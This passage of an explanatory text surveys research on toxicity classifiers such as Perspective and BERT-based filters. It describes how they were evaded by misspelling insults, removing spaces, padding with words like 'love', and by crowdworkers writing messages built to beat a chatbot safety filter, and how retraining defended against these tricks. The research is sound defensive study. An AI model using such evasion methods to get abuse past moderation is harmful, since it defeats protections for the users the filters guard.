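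Roberts found that the sarcastic remark "nice work, libtard" scored only 4 per cent, although it contained no misspelling and "libtard" was already a common political insult. The word may have been too new or too rare to appear often in the training comments. A word-based filter can't recognise insults it hasn't learned, and misspelled insults are one example.

### How far nine phrases can support the inference

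Hosseini and colleagues chose their phrases by hand from comments that already scored high. They describe an attacker who keeps trying changes until one works, and report that Perspective was somewhat robust when they misspelled insults at random. Their results therefore show that effective misspellings existed for all nine phrases, but not how often an ordinary typo would have hidden an insult. The journalists likewise had reason to print their strangest results.

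Selection is less of a problem for the negated phrases, since there are few ways to add "not" to a short sentence, but some of these phrases are still rude. "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated" could mean that they are some other kind of idiot, and "not stupid and ignorant with no class" may still mean that they have no class. "Will not screw you trump supporters" is still crude. Four phrases are fairly clear denials: "you're not an idiot", "They're not stupid", "they are not idiots" and "is not a moron". Their scores average 73 per cent, so the ambiguous phrases explain little of the overall result.

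Even a clear denial may deserve a toxicity score above zero. By Grice's reasoning, saying that someone is not an idiot suggests that the question had come up. People might find that mildly disrespectful, and Perspective was trained to estimate what people would object to. Hosseini and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the altered phrases, so the right scores are unknown, but it seems unlikely that nearly three quarters of raters would have called the four denials toxic.

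Jigsaw product manager CJ Adams praised the research in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017) and agreed that Perspective could only detect patterns resembling toxic examples it had already seen. Google had said at launch that the program scored comments by their similarity to ones that people had called toxic. "You're not an idiot" is very similar in wording to "you're an idiot." Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, also listed how people might game such a tool among the questions it wanted to study.

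### Repairing the spelling

Hosseini and colleagues proposed three defences, each with a cost:

- Developers could add misspelled insults with the correct labels to the training data, but they could never include every variant of every word.
- A spelling checker could correct comments before the classifier scores them, but it might cause more false alarms, for instance by turning an unfamiliar name into an insult.
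- A site could temporarily block users whose comments repeatedly exceed the threshold, which would limit their chances to experiment.

Blocking makes false alarms worse, because someone who writes several harmless sentences like "you're not an idiot" would lose the right to comment. None of the three defences helps with negation. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, expected Jigsaw to choose extra training data, according to the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*.

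*Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano, 2018) tested a kind of spelling checker using 24 of Perspective's sample comments. A program randomly distorted the insulting words, making 1,000 versions of each comment at a lighter level of distortion and 1,000 at a heavier one. Random distortion avoids the hand-picking of the earlier test. Perspective's mean score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter level and for 22 at the heavier one. The heavier level is weaker evidence, because people would also struggle to read some of those distortions.

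Their filter compared each comment with a list of insulting terms, looked for approximate matches and restored the normal spelling before Perspective scored the text. This brought the mean score back to within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments at the lighter level and 20 at the heavier one. Processing a comment took about twice as long.

The test favoured the filter, however. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano had compiled the list of terms from the same 24 comments, and they generated the distortions with a scheme from earlier work on the same filter. An insult missing from the list would have stayed disguised. They also distorted only toxic comments, so the results don't measure how often the filter would turn a harmless word into an insult, the risk Hosseini and colleagues had warned of.

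Electronics360 reported in 2018 that Jigsaw had updated Perspective since the misspelling study, but a team at Aalto University could still evade it by combining typos, altered word boundaries and added neutral words.

### Reading bytes instead of words

A more thorough remedy is to give up the fixed vocabulary. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a Jigsaw classifier that takes in a comment as bytes, the numbers with which computers store characters. In English text, each letter is one byte. The classifier learns for itself which neighbouring letters to treat as a unit:

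1. It turns every byte into a vector.
2. At each position in the text, it forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and computes a vector for each block.
3. A small scoring network gives the four blocks weights that add up to 1.
4. The classifier adds the block vectors together in proportion to their weights.
5. It averages neighbouring results to shorten the sequence, then passes them to a transformer, the type of network that BERT also uses.

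With X(b, i) for the vector of the block of size b at position i, and P(b, i) for its weight, the fourth step is:

combined vector at i = P(1, i) × X(1, i) + P(2, i) × X(2, i) + P(3, i) × X(3, i) + P(4, i) × X(4, i)

Training adjusts the weights along with the rest of the network. "Idiiot" is one byte longer than "idiot" and shares most of its short blocks, so the classifier receives similar information for both. BERT's fixed word pieces do not guarantee this similarity.

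To test this, Lees and colleagues took a public set of English comments and replaced random letters with substitutes that people can still read. They raised the share of altered letters from 0 to 50 per cent in steps of ten. On unaltered comments, the byte-level classifier, the older Perspective and two models with fixed vocabularies did about equally well. At every other level the byte-level classifier did best, though all four got worse as the alterations increased. None had been trained on altered text for the test.

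Lees and colleagues then trained two of the models on comments with 30 per cent of the letters altered. The byte-level classifier reached an AUC of 86.0, which they describe as a full recovery. A small version of mT5, a multilingual model that uses word pieces, reached 84.5, which was 2.1 points below its result on clean text. Hosseini and colleagues had doubted that training on misspellings was practical because there are too many of them. This result partly answers that doubt, since a model that processes individual letters does not need every variant in its training data. But random substitution is more regular than what people do to avoid a filter, and Lees and colleagues caution that their test does not represent real evasion.

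Handling altered spelling reduced the byte-level classifier's accuracy on ordinary English only slightly. On comments from Perspective's traffic, it had an AUC of 97.7, compared with 97.4 for the older Perspective and 98.2 for a version of BERT that Jigsaw had trained on online comments. In December 2021, Jigsaw began using a larger version of the byte-level classifier for ten new languages. English and the other existing languages kept their old models at first, so this launch did not fix the fault the 2017 study had found in English.

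### Negation after 2017

For negated comments, Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano tried a separate filter that deleted the negated insults. Perspective gave "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" a score of 86 per cent. Deleting "NOT idiots" lowered the score to 25 per cent, and replacing those words with "clever" lowered it to 24. Most of the original score must therefore have depended on the words "NOT idiots".

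Deleting negated insults lowered the scores of most of the 24 negated comments to below 0.5, but it is a crude remedy. "Don't tell me you're not an idiot" is an insult, and the filter would reduce it to "Don't tell me you're". Like a filter that ignores "not", it fails to consider the rest of the sentence, but it makes the opposite mistake of missing insults.

Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano also compared Perspective's scores from February and September 2017. The scores of the original insults had risen and those of the negated ones had tended to fall, which the researchers took as a sign that Jigsaw had improved its handling of negation. But negated comments still scored above 50 per cent, and the score of the sentence about Clinton voters rose from 81 per cent in the February study to 86 later, although the capital letters in "NOT" may have contributed.

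In their 2022 paper, Lees and colleagues tested mixed languages, emoji, altered spelling and bias, but not negated insults. Their results on covert toxicity, which is hostility without openly abusive words, suggest that reading text letter by letter does not solve problems of meaning. Even after further training to detect covert toxicity, the larger byte-level classifier reached an AUC of only 60.7, about the same as a version of mT5.

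In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested Perspective on a new set of examples chosen for their meaning and reported troubling shortcomings in several categories of toxicity.

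## Friendly words, polite hostility and rude friendliness

Someone can also try to get an insult past a filter by adding friendly words, without misspelling the insult. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested this in *All You Need is "Love"* on seven published classifiers for personal attacks and hate speech. Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of their race, religion, sex or another group characteristic.

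### Seven classifiers on unfamiliar texts

Two of the classifiers came from the Wikipedia study by Wulczyn and colleagues and used character n-grams. The other five used whole words and were trained on tweets. They were a logistic regression, which adds up word weights as the toy filter does; an LSTM, which processes words in order; and three copies of a network that combines convolution with a similar word-by-word step, each trained on a different set of tweets.

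Before attacking the classifiers, Gröndahl and colleagues tested six of them on one another's data and averaged the F1 scores for abusive and harmless texts. Each classifier scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on new texts from the collection it had trained on, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on the other collections.

Some of these scores are lower than a program would get by never flagging anything. About 12 per cent of the Wikipedia comments were attacks, so such a program would score about 0.47 on a test with that mix. The four classifiers trained on tweets scored between 0.11 and 0.23 on the Wikipedia comments, so they must have flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

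The researchers also tested tweets that people had labelled offensive but not hateful. Four of the classifiers labelled most of these hateful. A network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims seemed to do much better, labelling 89 per cent of the offensive tweets as not hateful, but only because its vocabulary was small. On average, over 40 per cent of the words in a tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text.

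Gröndahl and colleagues trained four of the designs on each collection in turn, and the designs' scores on any one collection differed by no more than seven points. They concluded that the networks had learned cues much like short sequences of words. Similar scores are only indirect evidence of similar cues, but the attacks tested the idea more directly.

### How a friendly word offsets an insult

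Suppose the toy filter gives "love" a weight of −2.5 because the word is rare in abusive training comments. "You are an idiot" has a sum of 2.0 and a score of 0.88. Adding "love" at the end lowers the sum to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, the same as if the insult were missing. Many neutral words together can have a similar effect. Adding thirty with a weight of −0.1 each instead would lower the sum to −1.0 and the score to 0.27.

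Readers would still see the insult. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding abuse makes a harmless text abusive, but abuse stays abusive when harmless words are added. A classifier that sums word weights misses this difference, because it lets harmless words offset abusive ones. Forbidding negative weights would stop "love" from lowering the score, but it would also stop "not" from doing so, and "you are not an idiot" would score as high as the insult.

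In one attack, the researchers added 10 to 50 randomly chosen common English words to every hateful test text. In another, they removed all the spaces, and in a third they removed the spaces and added the single word "love". The table gives F1 for hateful texts.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Common words added | Common words added, after retraining | Spaces removed | Spaces removed, "love" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
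| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Small neural network, characters | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Combined network, hateful tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Combined network, racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Combined network, refugee and Muslim tweets | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, racist or sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
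| Logistic regression, words | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The experiment that gave the paper its title is weak evidence about the effect of adding "love". Removing the spaces had already reduced the word-based classifiers' scores to almost zero, because it turned each text into one unknown string. The character-based classifiers' scores fell much less, and adding "love" lowered them by only one or two more points. The experiment that padded texts with common words is better evidence that harmless words can offset abusive ones, because it left the abusive text unchanged.

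Character n-grams gave no special protection against padding. Both character-based classifiers lost at least 25 points, while one of the word-based networks lost less and the word-based logistic regression lost only two. The logistic regression's training data had a large third class for tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Common words are not evidence for that class, so padding seldom moved a hateful tweet into it.

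Perspective now gave most of the misspelled phrases from the 2017 study much higher scores. But removing the spaces and adding "love" lowered the scores of all nine original phrases from at least 0.88 to below 0.40, the upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic". Eight of them scored between 0.35 and 0.37, very close to the 0.34 that Perspective had given to most unknown strings a year earlier. The missing spaces may therefore have caused most of the drop here too, although the ninth phrase fell further, to 0.15.

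The researchers retrained the classifiers after adding altered copies of the training texts. On texts padded with common words, the six two-class classifiers then scored within seven points of their original results. Padding texts from both classes weakens the link between the added words and harmlessness, much as rewriting film reviews weakened the link between "horror" and a bad verdict. But retraining made the word-based logistic regression slightly worse, and it didn't help word-based classifiers when the spaces were missing, because every joined-up text was a new string. The character-based classifiers could avoid that problem by ignoring spaces, which lowered their scores by at most three points.

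All seven classifiers predate BERT, so these figures are weak evidence about current filters. The asymmetry is still a problem for any classifier that judges a text as a whole.

### Finding hostility without hostile words

A writer can hurt someone without using an insult. In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, Han and Tsvetkov (2020) call abuse that existing classifiers miss "veiled toxicity". It includes code words, microaggressions (subtle and often unintended slights against a group) and condescension (treating somebody as inferior, often in a kindly or helpful tone). In one of their examples, a writer declares love for a gay person, then adds, "I just prefer the straight part of you to the gay part".

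Random samples of social media posts contain few such remarks, and a search for abusive words would not find them. Han and Tsvetkov therefore started with 45,000 posts that crowdworkers had rated for offensiveness. They kept the posts that targeted a group and that most raters had found offensive, then took the roughly 3,000 with the lowest Perspective scores. These posts scored 0.17 on average, the same as a random sample from Reddit. A similar number of the offensive posts scored above 0.8.

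The researchers then trained a BERT classifier to copy Perspective's labels. It recognised 97.2 per cent of the openly offensive test posts but 1.2 per cent of the veiled ones. The second figure mainly shows that BERT copied Perspective faithfully, because the researchers had selected veiled posts that Perspective scored as harmless. For the same reason, it does not measure how much veiled abuse Perspective misses in general.

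Not all the selected posts were politely worded. Some contained open misogyny or a racial slur that Perspective had failed to flag. Han and Tsvetkov list unfamiliar insults, unusual spelling and differences from Perspective's training comments as other possible reasons for the misses. The set as a whole is therefore a poor test of whether classifiers rely on abusive words, although individual posts such as the one about the "gay part" are better evidence.

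The researchers' main aim was to find more veiled abuse without having people read thousands of harmless posts. Their best method traced errors back to the training data:

1. They took 100 posts that people knew to be veiled abuse but the classifier labelled harmless.
2. For each of these known posts, they calculated how the numbers inside the classifier would have to change to fit the wrong label, "harmless", better. This list of changes is called a gradient.
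3. They calculated a gradient for every training post with its existing label, and compared the two lists.
4. They ranked the training posts by how closely their gradients agreed with those of the known posts.

With g for a gradient at one stage of training, the comparison is:

influence = sum over all stages of g(training post) · g(known post)

A high value means that learning the training post's label also pushed the classifier towards calling the known abuse harmless, so the post is itself likely to be mislabelled abuse. Of the 2,000 highest-ranked posts, 961 were veiled abuse, compared with about 400 in a random sample of posts labelled harmless. Han and Tsvetkov then corrected labels and retrained the classifier.

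| Labels used in training | Veiled abuse recognised (%) | Harmless posts passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective's labels | 1.2 | 99.6 |
| Errors corrected in the top 2,000 posts | 37.5 | 97.6 |
| All of the top 2,000 relabelled as abuse | 51.1 | 87.6 |
| Every label correct | 76.0 | 94.8 |

Relabelling all 2,000 posts required no human work but made false alarms far more common. If 50 of 1,000 comments were veiled abuse, the resulting classifier would catch about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 118 others. Even with every label correct, the classifier missed about a quarter of the veiled posts.

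### Asking raters about hidden meanings

Researchers at Google and Jigsaw then used a similar selection on comments from news websites. Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, started with about 400,000 comments that people had rated for toxicity and for mentions of groups. They chose about 50,000 that had low Perspective scores, at least one rater who saw an attack on a group, and no more than 40 per cent of raters who called them toxic. After reading a sample, they defined five kinds of covert toxicity:

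- Microaggressions are subtle discrimination against a group.
- Obfuscation hides abuse behind deliberate misspellings, code words or indirect references.
- Emoji and emoticons can be used offensively.
- Sarcasm and humour present something offensive as a joke.
- Masked harm is a threat in seemingly inoffensive language.

Condescension is not a category of its own, although some microaggressions are condescending.

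The crowdworkers found the task difficult. In an early version, 43 per cent mislabelled "Peter is an idiot", which was meant as an easy example of open abuse. The researchers added two questions for raters to consider first: whether they could identify a clearly toxic word in the comment, and whether a community it didn't name might find it derogatory. The error rate on the test comment fell to 5 per cent.

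Raters chose "not offensive" in 49.7 per cent of ratings, "covertly offensive" in 38.1 per cent and "overtly offensive" in 10.8 per cent. Humour and sarcasm made up 33.2 per cent of the covert category, and obfuscation made up 25.7 per cent. Raters agreed more often about obfuscation than about humour or emoji, so these labels, like those for the sarcastic tweets, are least certain where the meaning depends most on tone.

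Nario and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on the ordinary toxicity labels and another on both those and the new labels. In the examples below, the second classifier gave high scores to two remarks that contain no abusive words.

| Comment | Perspective | BERT, toxicity labels | BERT, covert labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise that somebody studies engineering, ending "I always picture them as men" | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
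| A claim that minorities are not oppressed, since so many people pretend to belong to one | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| A question about a wrestling hall of fame | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| "you are an idiot" | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

These examples make the classifier look better than it was. On the news comments, training on the covert labels raised the average score of covertly toxic comments from 0.21 to 0.44, but the AUC rose only from 52 to 59, still close to chance, so the training must have raised the scores of many other comments too. On about 12,000 posts from the collection that Han and Tsvetkov had used, the AUC rose from 67 to 78, but at a threshold of 0.5 the retrained classifier still found only 18 per cent of the covert abuse.

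Another lexical cue, the names of groups, may explain the gap between the two tests. Every news comment in the test mentioned a group, according to at least one rater, so a group's name could not help the classifier tell abusive comments from harmless ones. In the other test, the abusive posts all attacked a group, but many of the harmless ones may not have mentioned any, so a classifier could do fairly well by giving higher scores to posts that named a group. Nario and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the raters' disagreement over the news comments must also have lowered the classifier's performance on them.

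Covertly toxic examples are still hard to find. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026), which covers combined images and text, uses language models to write them. One program drafts an openly toxic scene, and another replaces explicit signs such as knives or drugs with plausible substitutes such as specialised tools or flour. This produces covert examples on demand, but the substitutions can make a scene harmless. A classifier that recognises these examples may also have learned patterns typical of the program that wrote them, as happened with the rewritten film reviews.

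### Swearing among friends

Classifiers also make the reverse error of mistaking rough but friendly language for abuse. Gröndahl and colleagues showed this by inserting a common swear word, written here as F, into harmless sentences and submitting them to Perspective. The last column converts the change in score to the toy filter's sum, z.

| Original | With the swear word | Score before | Score after | Rise in z |
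|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are great | You are F great | 0.03 | 0.82 | 5.0 |
| I love you | I F love you | 0.02 | 0.77 | 5.1 |
| I am so tired | I am F tired | 0.06 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| Food is amazing | Food is F amazing | 0.02 | 0.68 | 4.6 |

The swear word raised z by about the same amount in a compliment, a declaration of love, a complaint about tiredness and praise for food, as it would if the filter gave the word one fixed weight. By comparison, adding "not" to the insults in the 2017 study had lowered z by less than 1. The researchers hand-picked only a few sentences, but readers can tell without extra context that none of them attacks anyone. The sentences are therefore clearer evidence that filters rely on single words than most covert abuse is.

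People also swear to show goodwill in real conversations. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) used a classifier to look for Wikipedia discussions that had turned hostile. Several comments the classifier flagged as toxic were plainly sarcastic or self-deprecating and seemed to use foul language to strengthen a friendly exchange. This finding comes from an informal check of the results, so there is no error rate.

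Linguists call such language mock impoliteness. The words are conventionally rude, but speaker and hearer both know from the context that no offence is meant. In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) quote a tweet in which the drag queen Darienne Lake congratulates a friend for appearing on the television show American Idol: "So proud of this bitch." They explain that mock insults help queer people bond and build a thick skin against abuse from outsiders, who use many of the same words.

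In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to compare the toxicity levels of prominent American drag queens' Twitter accounts with those of white nationalists' accounts. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored higher than the white nationalists'. The researchers also read tweets themselves and found cases in which Perspective had treated a conventionally offensive word as hostile although it had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech. According to Díaz and colleagues, the researchers set playful tweets by drag queens beside racist tweets with low scores.

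An account's average score is a rough measure because it rises with the amount of swearing, and one account can average higher than another even if most of its tweets stay below any threshold a site would use. The comparison also depends on who was still posting publicly. White nationalists who wanted to keep their accounts had good reason to avoid openly abusive words. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hatred, reports in *Language of White Supremacy* that white supremacists use little profanity in their online conversations. The study thus compared a group that swears playfully with one that can be hateful in clean language, so it was a severe test of Perspective and did not measure its usual accuracy. It also measured only scores, not whether any platform removed the tweets.

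Later work on other queer users had similar results. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports that classifiers were more likely to mislabel tweets by non-binary people as toxic. The less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity. The researchers suspect that the classifiers mistake language common in queer communities for abuse. The pattern across groups is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the groups may also write about different things.

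A stranger who saw a drag queen's tweet on its own might misread it, just as they might misread the sarcastic comment about Ted Cruz. Díaz and colleagues stress that a Twitter post reaches people far outside its intended audience. Even within the drag community, a newcomer may take a mock insult for malice. These false alarms are therefore partly due to missing context, which makes them weaker evidence of how a classifier uses words than "Food is F amazing" is.

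### Whether polite hostility is toxic

One defence of Perspective is that its developers built it to detect rudeness, and a polite sentence is not rude, even if its message is hateful. On this view, the low scores for covert abuse are not errors, and a site that wants to remove hateful ideas needs a different tool.

Jigsaw's definition only partly supports this defence, because it includes disrespect and the likelihood that people will leave a discussion, as well as rudeness. A woman who hears that engineers should be men may well leave. Jigsaw's own researchers did not read it so narrowly either, since Nario and colleagues described covert abuse as a gap in toxicity classifiers that they wanted to close.

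The human ratings support the defence better, because Perspective's scores predict what share of people would call a comment toxic. Nario and colleagues chose comments that at most 40 per cent of the original raters had called toxic, so a score of 0.3 for such a comment may be accurate. Many more raters noticed something offensive when the instructions asked them to look for hidden meanings. For these comments, the fault may lie in the question the original raters were asked, not in how the classifier processed the words. Errors on the posts Han and Tsvetkov chose are harder to excuse, because most raters found those posts offensive without such prompting, although they were asked about offence, not toxicity.

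Whether a comment counts as toxic also depends on who rates it. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A classifier that predicts the average rater's opinion will underestimate how often these groups find comments toxic. The finding also suggests that queer raters would not necessarily give rude language lower toxicity scores. They might excuse a drag queen's joke and still object to more comments overall.

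Díaz and colleagues also object to the definition because people who face microaggressions every day may stay in a discussion and still suffer from them, so counting who leaves is a poor measure of harm. They suspect that the criterion mainly suits companies that want to keep users engaged. In *From Hate Speech to Toxicity*, Bortone and Pasta (2026) write that hate speech has been a central category in public policy for 25 years, while online platforms have increasingly favoured toxicity, a broader category that is easier to put into operation. They associate this change with depoliticisation. The word "toxic" can describe a quarrel between equals as readily as an attack on a minority.

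Díaz and colleagues propose judging offensive language by the relationship between the people involved and by its effects. They admit that mutual consent is not enough, because two homophobes could happily exchange slurs about gay people. Their standard would require evidence that nobody is harmed, and a program cannot get that from one comment in isolation.

A site cannot catch polite hostility just by adjusting the threshold. The remark about engineers scored 0.28, while "You are F great" had scored 0.82 three years earlier. If both scores came from the same version of Perspective, any threshold low enough to flag the remark would also flag the compliment. ADL recommends giving profanity less weight and paying more attention to the message. The first change would reduce false alarms on friendly swearing, but it would not by itself raise the score of a polite insult.

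## Crowdworkers against an offensive-language filter, 2019

Developers can repair a filter by adding the messages that fooled it to its training data. Attackers can then look for another way past it, so a single repair shows little about how well the filter will resist later attacks. Dinan and colleagues, a team mostly from Facebook AI Research, ran several rounds of attack and repair to see whether a filter became harder to fool. They had chatbots in mind, because some users deliberately provoke them, and such attacks had led the developers of the chatbot Tay to shut it down. The team's method extends the 2017 contest over film reviews, using crowdworkers instead of research teams and adding a retraining stage.

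### Three rounds of attack and retraining

The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia comments, combining labels such as threat, insult and obscene into a single class, "offensive". The filter's F1 for that class was 83.4.
2. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the filter marked as safe, until the researchers had 1,000 of them.
3. The researchers retrained the filter on these messages together with the Wikipedia comments.
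4. They repeated the attack and the retraining twice. In these later rounds, a message counted only if it got past both the original filter and the latest one.

The instructions described an offensive message as one that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat between people who had just met online. Half the time, the workers also received a topic, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger, to make the messages more varied. They saw immediately whether the filter had flagged each message. They could earn up to five points per session, with two attempts at each point. The researchers paid them for the task, but the points had no cash value.

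| Filter under attack | Average score out of 5 | Messages that got through (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 74.3 |
| Retrained after round 1 | 2.56 | 31.1 |
| Retrained after round 2 | 1.6 | 18.3 |
| Retrained after round 3, with workers replying in a dialogue | 2.89 | 76.8 |

The original filter was easy to beat, despite its good F1 on Wikipedia comments. By the third round, 65 per cent of the workers' messages got past it but not the latest filter. The workers' falling scores alone do not show that the filter had become better at interpreting messages. A filter that flagged everything would have reduced every score to zero, so the number of false alarms also matters.

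### What the workers wrote

For comparison, Dinan and colleagues asked workers to write another 3,000 offensive messages without any filter to beat. Annotators then labeled 100 of these messages and 100 adversarial ones from the first round, without being told which were which.

| Feature | Ordinary messages (%) | Adversarial messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13 | 0 |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12 | 5 |
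| Negation | 12 | 23 |
| Figurative language | 11 | 19 |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8 | 14 |
| Sarcasm | 3 | 6 |

The sarcasm figures are based on only three and six messages, so the doubling means very little. The differences in figurative language and world knowledge could also be due to chance, and the difference in negation is borderline. Only the difference in profanity is clear from this sample, and a count across all the messages confirms it. Swear words appeared in 18.2 per cent of ordinary messages, compared with 2.6 per cent in the first adversarial round and 1.2 per cent in the third, evidently because workers found that the filter caught swearing.

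One of the figurative messages used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass". None of its words is offensive by itself, and a reader has to know that calling people snakes accuses them of treachery. Understanding other messages required knowing that many cultures find eating cats offensive. A filter that looks for abusive words would miss both kinds of message, but so would one that interpreted sentences well and lacked this knowledge. Unlike a minimal pair, these messages don't distinguish between the two reasons for failure.

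The percentages for adversarial messages add up to 67, so at least 33 of the 100 messages had none of the listed features. Their subjects may have helped them get through. Bullying made up 60 per cent of the ordinary messages but only 28 per cent of the adversarial ones. The adversarial messages more often attacked a protected group or were sexual. Wikipedia editors seldom write about these subjects, which may be why some messages beat the filter, however they were worded.

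Dinan and colleagues relate the frequent negation to the 2017 finding by Hosseini and colleagues that Perspective handled "not" badly, but the two results concern opposite errors. Perspective wrongly flagged sentences that denied an insult, while the workers used negation in offensive messages that the filter missed. "You are not worth talking to", for example, would be an insult without any abusive word. A filter that reacted to "idiot" and ignored "not" would make both errors, but the second could also have other causes.

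### What retraining gained

The researchers tested each filter on messages kept out of its training data. They also trained filters on the ordinary offensive messages to see whether any extra data would have helped as much. The table gives F1 for offensive texts.

| Test texts | Original filter | 3,000 ordinary messages added | Adversarial round 1 added | Rounds 1–2 added | Rounds 1–3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
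| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| All adversarial rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The zeros are by design, because the researchers kept a message only if the filters under attack had passed it. Those filters therefore necessarily missed every offensive message from that round. The zeros exaggerate the rise from 40.6 to 55.5 to 67.6 in the last row, because only the final filter has no zero among its three rounds.

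Comparing the final filter with the one trained on ordinary messages is fairer, since workers wrote none of the test messages to fool either filter. The test contained 300 offensive messages and 2,700 harmless ones. According to the published precision and recall, the final filter recognised 195 of the offensive messages and wrongly flagged 82 of the harmless ones. The filter trained on ordinary messages recognised only 86 and wrongly flagged 26. Training on adversarial messages thus helped the filter recognise other adversarial messages much more than training on the same number of ordinary ones did.

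Results on the third round alone support this. The filter trained on 3,000 ordinary messages caught eight of the 100 offensive messages from that round, while the one trained on the first 1,000 adversarial messages caught 22. The next filter, from the second retraining, had missed all 22. The second retraining may have undone part of the first, or the two filters may have differed by chance, as separately trained networks often do.

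Workers never attacked the final filter with isolated messages, because the next attack used dialogues. Its score of 67.6 therefore measures only how well it recognised earlier kinds of attack. How many points a fourth group of workers would have scored against it is unknown.

### What retraining cost

On Wikipedia comments, the final filter had lower precision than the original (71.4% versus 85.3%) but higher recall (86.1% versus 81.5%). In a set of 1,000 comments with 100 offensive ones, the original filter would catch about 82 of the offensive comments and wrongly flag about 14 harmless ones. The final filter would catch about 86 but wrongly flag about 35, more than twice as many.

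Part of the fall in the workers' scores may therefore have come from the filters becoming more likely to flag any message. This can't explain the whole fall, because the final filter flagged 65 per cent of the offensive test messages in the adversarial rounds but only 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

That test was easier than it looks, however, because the workers wrote only offensive messages, and the harmless ones all came from ConvAI2, a collection of friendly conversations between pairs of people getting to know each other. A classifier could do fairly well by learning to tell small talk from messages written to beat a filter. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar weakness in their rewritten film reviews, which BERT could often distinguish from the originals by style.

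Most of the loss on Wikipedia comments must have come from the adversarial messages rather than the friendly conversations. The filter trained on ordinary offensive messages was trained on the same friendly conversations, and its precision on Wikipedia comments fell only to 82.2. The adversarial messages contain few openly offensive words, so a filter has to learn weaker signs of hostility, which harmless comments often share.

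### Whether "not" could become a cue for offence

Retraining a filter that has ignored "not" could lead it to treat the word as a sign of abuse. The word appeared in 2.8 per cent of the ordinary offensive messages, compared with 5.8, 5.5 and 9.8 per cent of those in the three adversarial rounds.

Whether this turns "not" into a cue depends on how often it occurs in the harmless messages, which Dinan and colleagues do not report. In a naive Bayes classifier, the weight of a word is roughly:

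weight = ln(share of offensive messages with the word / share of harmless messages with it)

Suppose 9.8 per cent of the offensive messages contain "not", as in the third round. The weight on "not" is almost zero if 10 per cent of the harmless messages also contain it, but about 1.2 if only 3 per cent do. With a weight of 1.2, the toy filter from the opening chapter, whose bias is −0.5, would score "the bus is not late" at 0.67 and flag it.

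BERT can learn combinations of words, so it could avoid this mistake. The training data also included the Wikipedia comments, where editors who disagree presumably write "not" in many harmless sentences. But Huang and colleagues found in another task that training on rewritten examples may have strengthened a false association between negation and contradiction, so the risk is real. Dinan and colleagues did not test the filter with minimal pairs, which could have shown whether it makes this mistake. They also did not sort the new false alarms on Wikipedia comments by whether they contained a negation.

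*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) shows how to reduce the risk. Annotators tried to fool a hate speech classifier in four rounds. From the second round on, half of each round's texts were edited versions of the other half, with just enough changed to reverse the label. One common edit made an attack harmless by negating it, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Annotators also wrote hateful texts that used negation. Because "not" appears in both hateful and harmless texts, a classifier gains little from treating the word as evidence for either label.

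Results on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that includes harmless ones resembling hate speech, are consistent with this reasoning. After the first round of retraining, which used no edited pairs, the classifier got 91 per cent of the hateful sentences right but only 67 per cent of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on the harmless sentences was lower than before retraining, a loss like the one on Wikipedia comments. The final classifier got 95 per cent of the hateful sentences and 93 per cent of the harmless ones right. The edited pairs may not explain all of this improvement, because the first round's texts were 65 per cent hateful, while those in later rounds were evenly split between hateful and harmless.

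### Offence that depends on the conversation

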